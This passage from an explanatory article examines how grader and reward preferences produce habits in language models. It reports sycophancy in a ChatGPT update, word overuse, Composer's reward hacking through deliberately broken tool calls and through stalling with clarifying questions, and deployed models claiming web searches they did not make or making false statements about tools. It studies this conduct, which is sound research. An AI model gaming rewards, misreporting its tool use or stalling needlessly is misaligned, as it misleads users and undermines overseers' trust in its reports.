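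General benchmarks may not reveal this kind of problem either. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models endorsed false beliefs more often, but their standard benchmark scores stayed about the same.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem together. A run with every change except the user ratings would show how much the ratings mattered, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

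The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated from the spread of such words that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Different models also overuse the same words. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models. A preference shared by many graders could produce this overlap, but so could similar pretraining text or models training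 on one another's outputs.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human preferences favour such words. They asked two versions of Llama 3.2-3B to continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and Meta had trained the other further, partly with DPO on preference comparisons. Per million words, "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses in the base model to 124.9 in the trained one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model, and all but one of them more than the human authors had.

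Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write many versions of the same abstracts. They made 30 pairs, each with one version rich in these words and another of similar length with few of them. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where companies often recruit raters. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The preference was small, even though Juzek and Ward had picked pairs that differed as much as possible.

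Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524 / 0.476) = 0.096. With a KL penalty weight of 0.04, that allows a shift of 2.4 logits, which would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by 11. By Juzek and Ward's scoring, the average difference between the versions in a pair was equivalent to about two extra uses of "underscore". If each use contributed equally, the word would become about 3.3 times as common.

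In fact it became 29 times as common. Meta may have used a weaker penalty, or its raters may have had stronger preferences. Other parts of training could also have contributed, although Juzek and Ward note that instruction tuning and safety training are not known to cause word overuse.

The preference also varied by word. "Nuanced" showed the largest increase, yet participants chose word-rich versions containing it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the others. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put participants off. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their earlier paper, reported a similar reaction to "delve" in an experiment with 201 participants from India. Meta's raters may have judged these words differently if they worked before the words became notorious.

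The ratings show that people slightly prefer many of these words, but not that this preference caused the overuse. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings, and they compared Llama only before and after its further training, so they couldn't see how the habit grew. They suggest recruiting a more varied group of raters or rebalancing the preference data. They leave open whether developers should intervene at all, since the words may suit the raters' tastes and annoy only some users.

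### Broken tool calls in Composer

A habit can also come from a gap in the reward rules. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an example from training its model Composer, which has to call a tool to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so these never earned a negative reward. Other failed attempts did, and became less likely with training. Composer therefore learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

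This preference depended on how hard the task was. If honest attempts at a task have an average advantage of −0.5, a discarded broken call is worth 0.5 more than an attempt. On an easy task, where attempts usually succeed, the broken call is worth less. The bias therefore consistently favored broken calls on hard tasks, and the policy could learn to tell hard tasks from easy ones. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

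In the second example, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to code, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Rules that Cursor had written directly explain both habits, so their link to the reward is easier to establish than it is for goblins or flattery.

### Habits that are harder to notice

Users or employees discovered several of these cases by noticing something odd. Goblins stand out in an answer about software, but an equally large shift toward confident wording could easily go unnoticed. Developers also choose which cases to publish. So although the known cases suggest that a grader's preference can reach a released model, they can't show how often this happens or how large the typical shift is.

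Systematic counts depend less on what people happen to notice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and its rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Between the same two versions, false statements about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6. These rates alone don't explain the changes.

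Changes in what users ask can also affect such counts. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. One name can also refer to different versions of a model. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch to reduce repeated tool calls, but kept the name.

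Williams and colleagues had new models regenerate responses in conversations from earlier deployments, so that users' requests stayed constant. The method predicted many changes well, but it estimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 1.7 per 100,000 turns when the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the test setup differed from the live service. With a setup closer to the live service, a developer could give the same conversations to two models trained with different graders and make the kind of paired comparison that Kim and Choi made with small models, but on real user requests.
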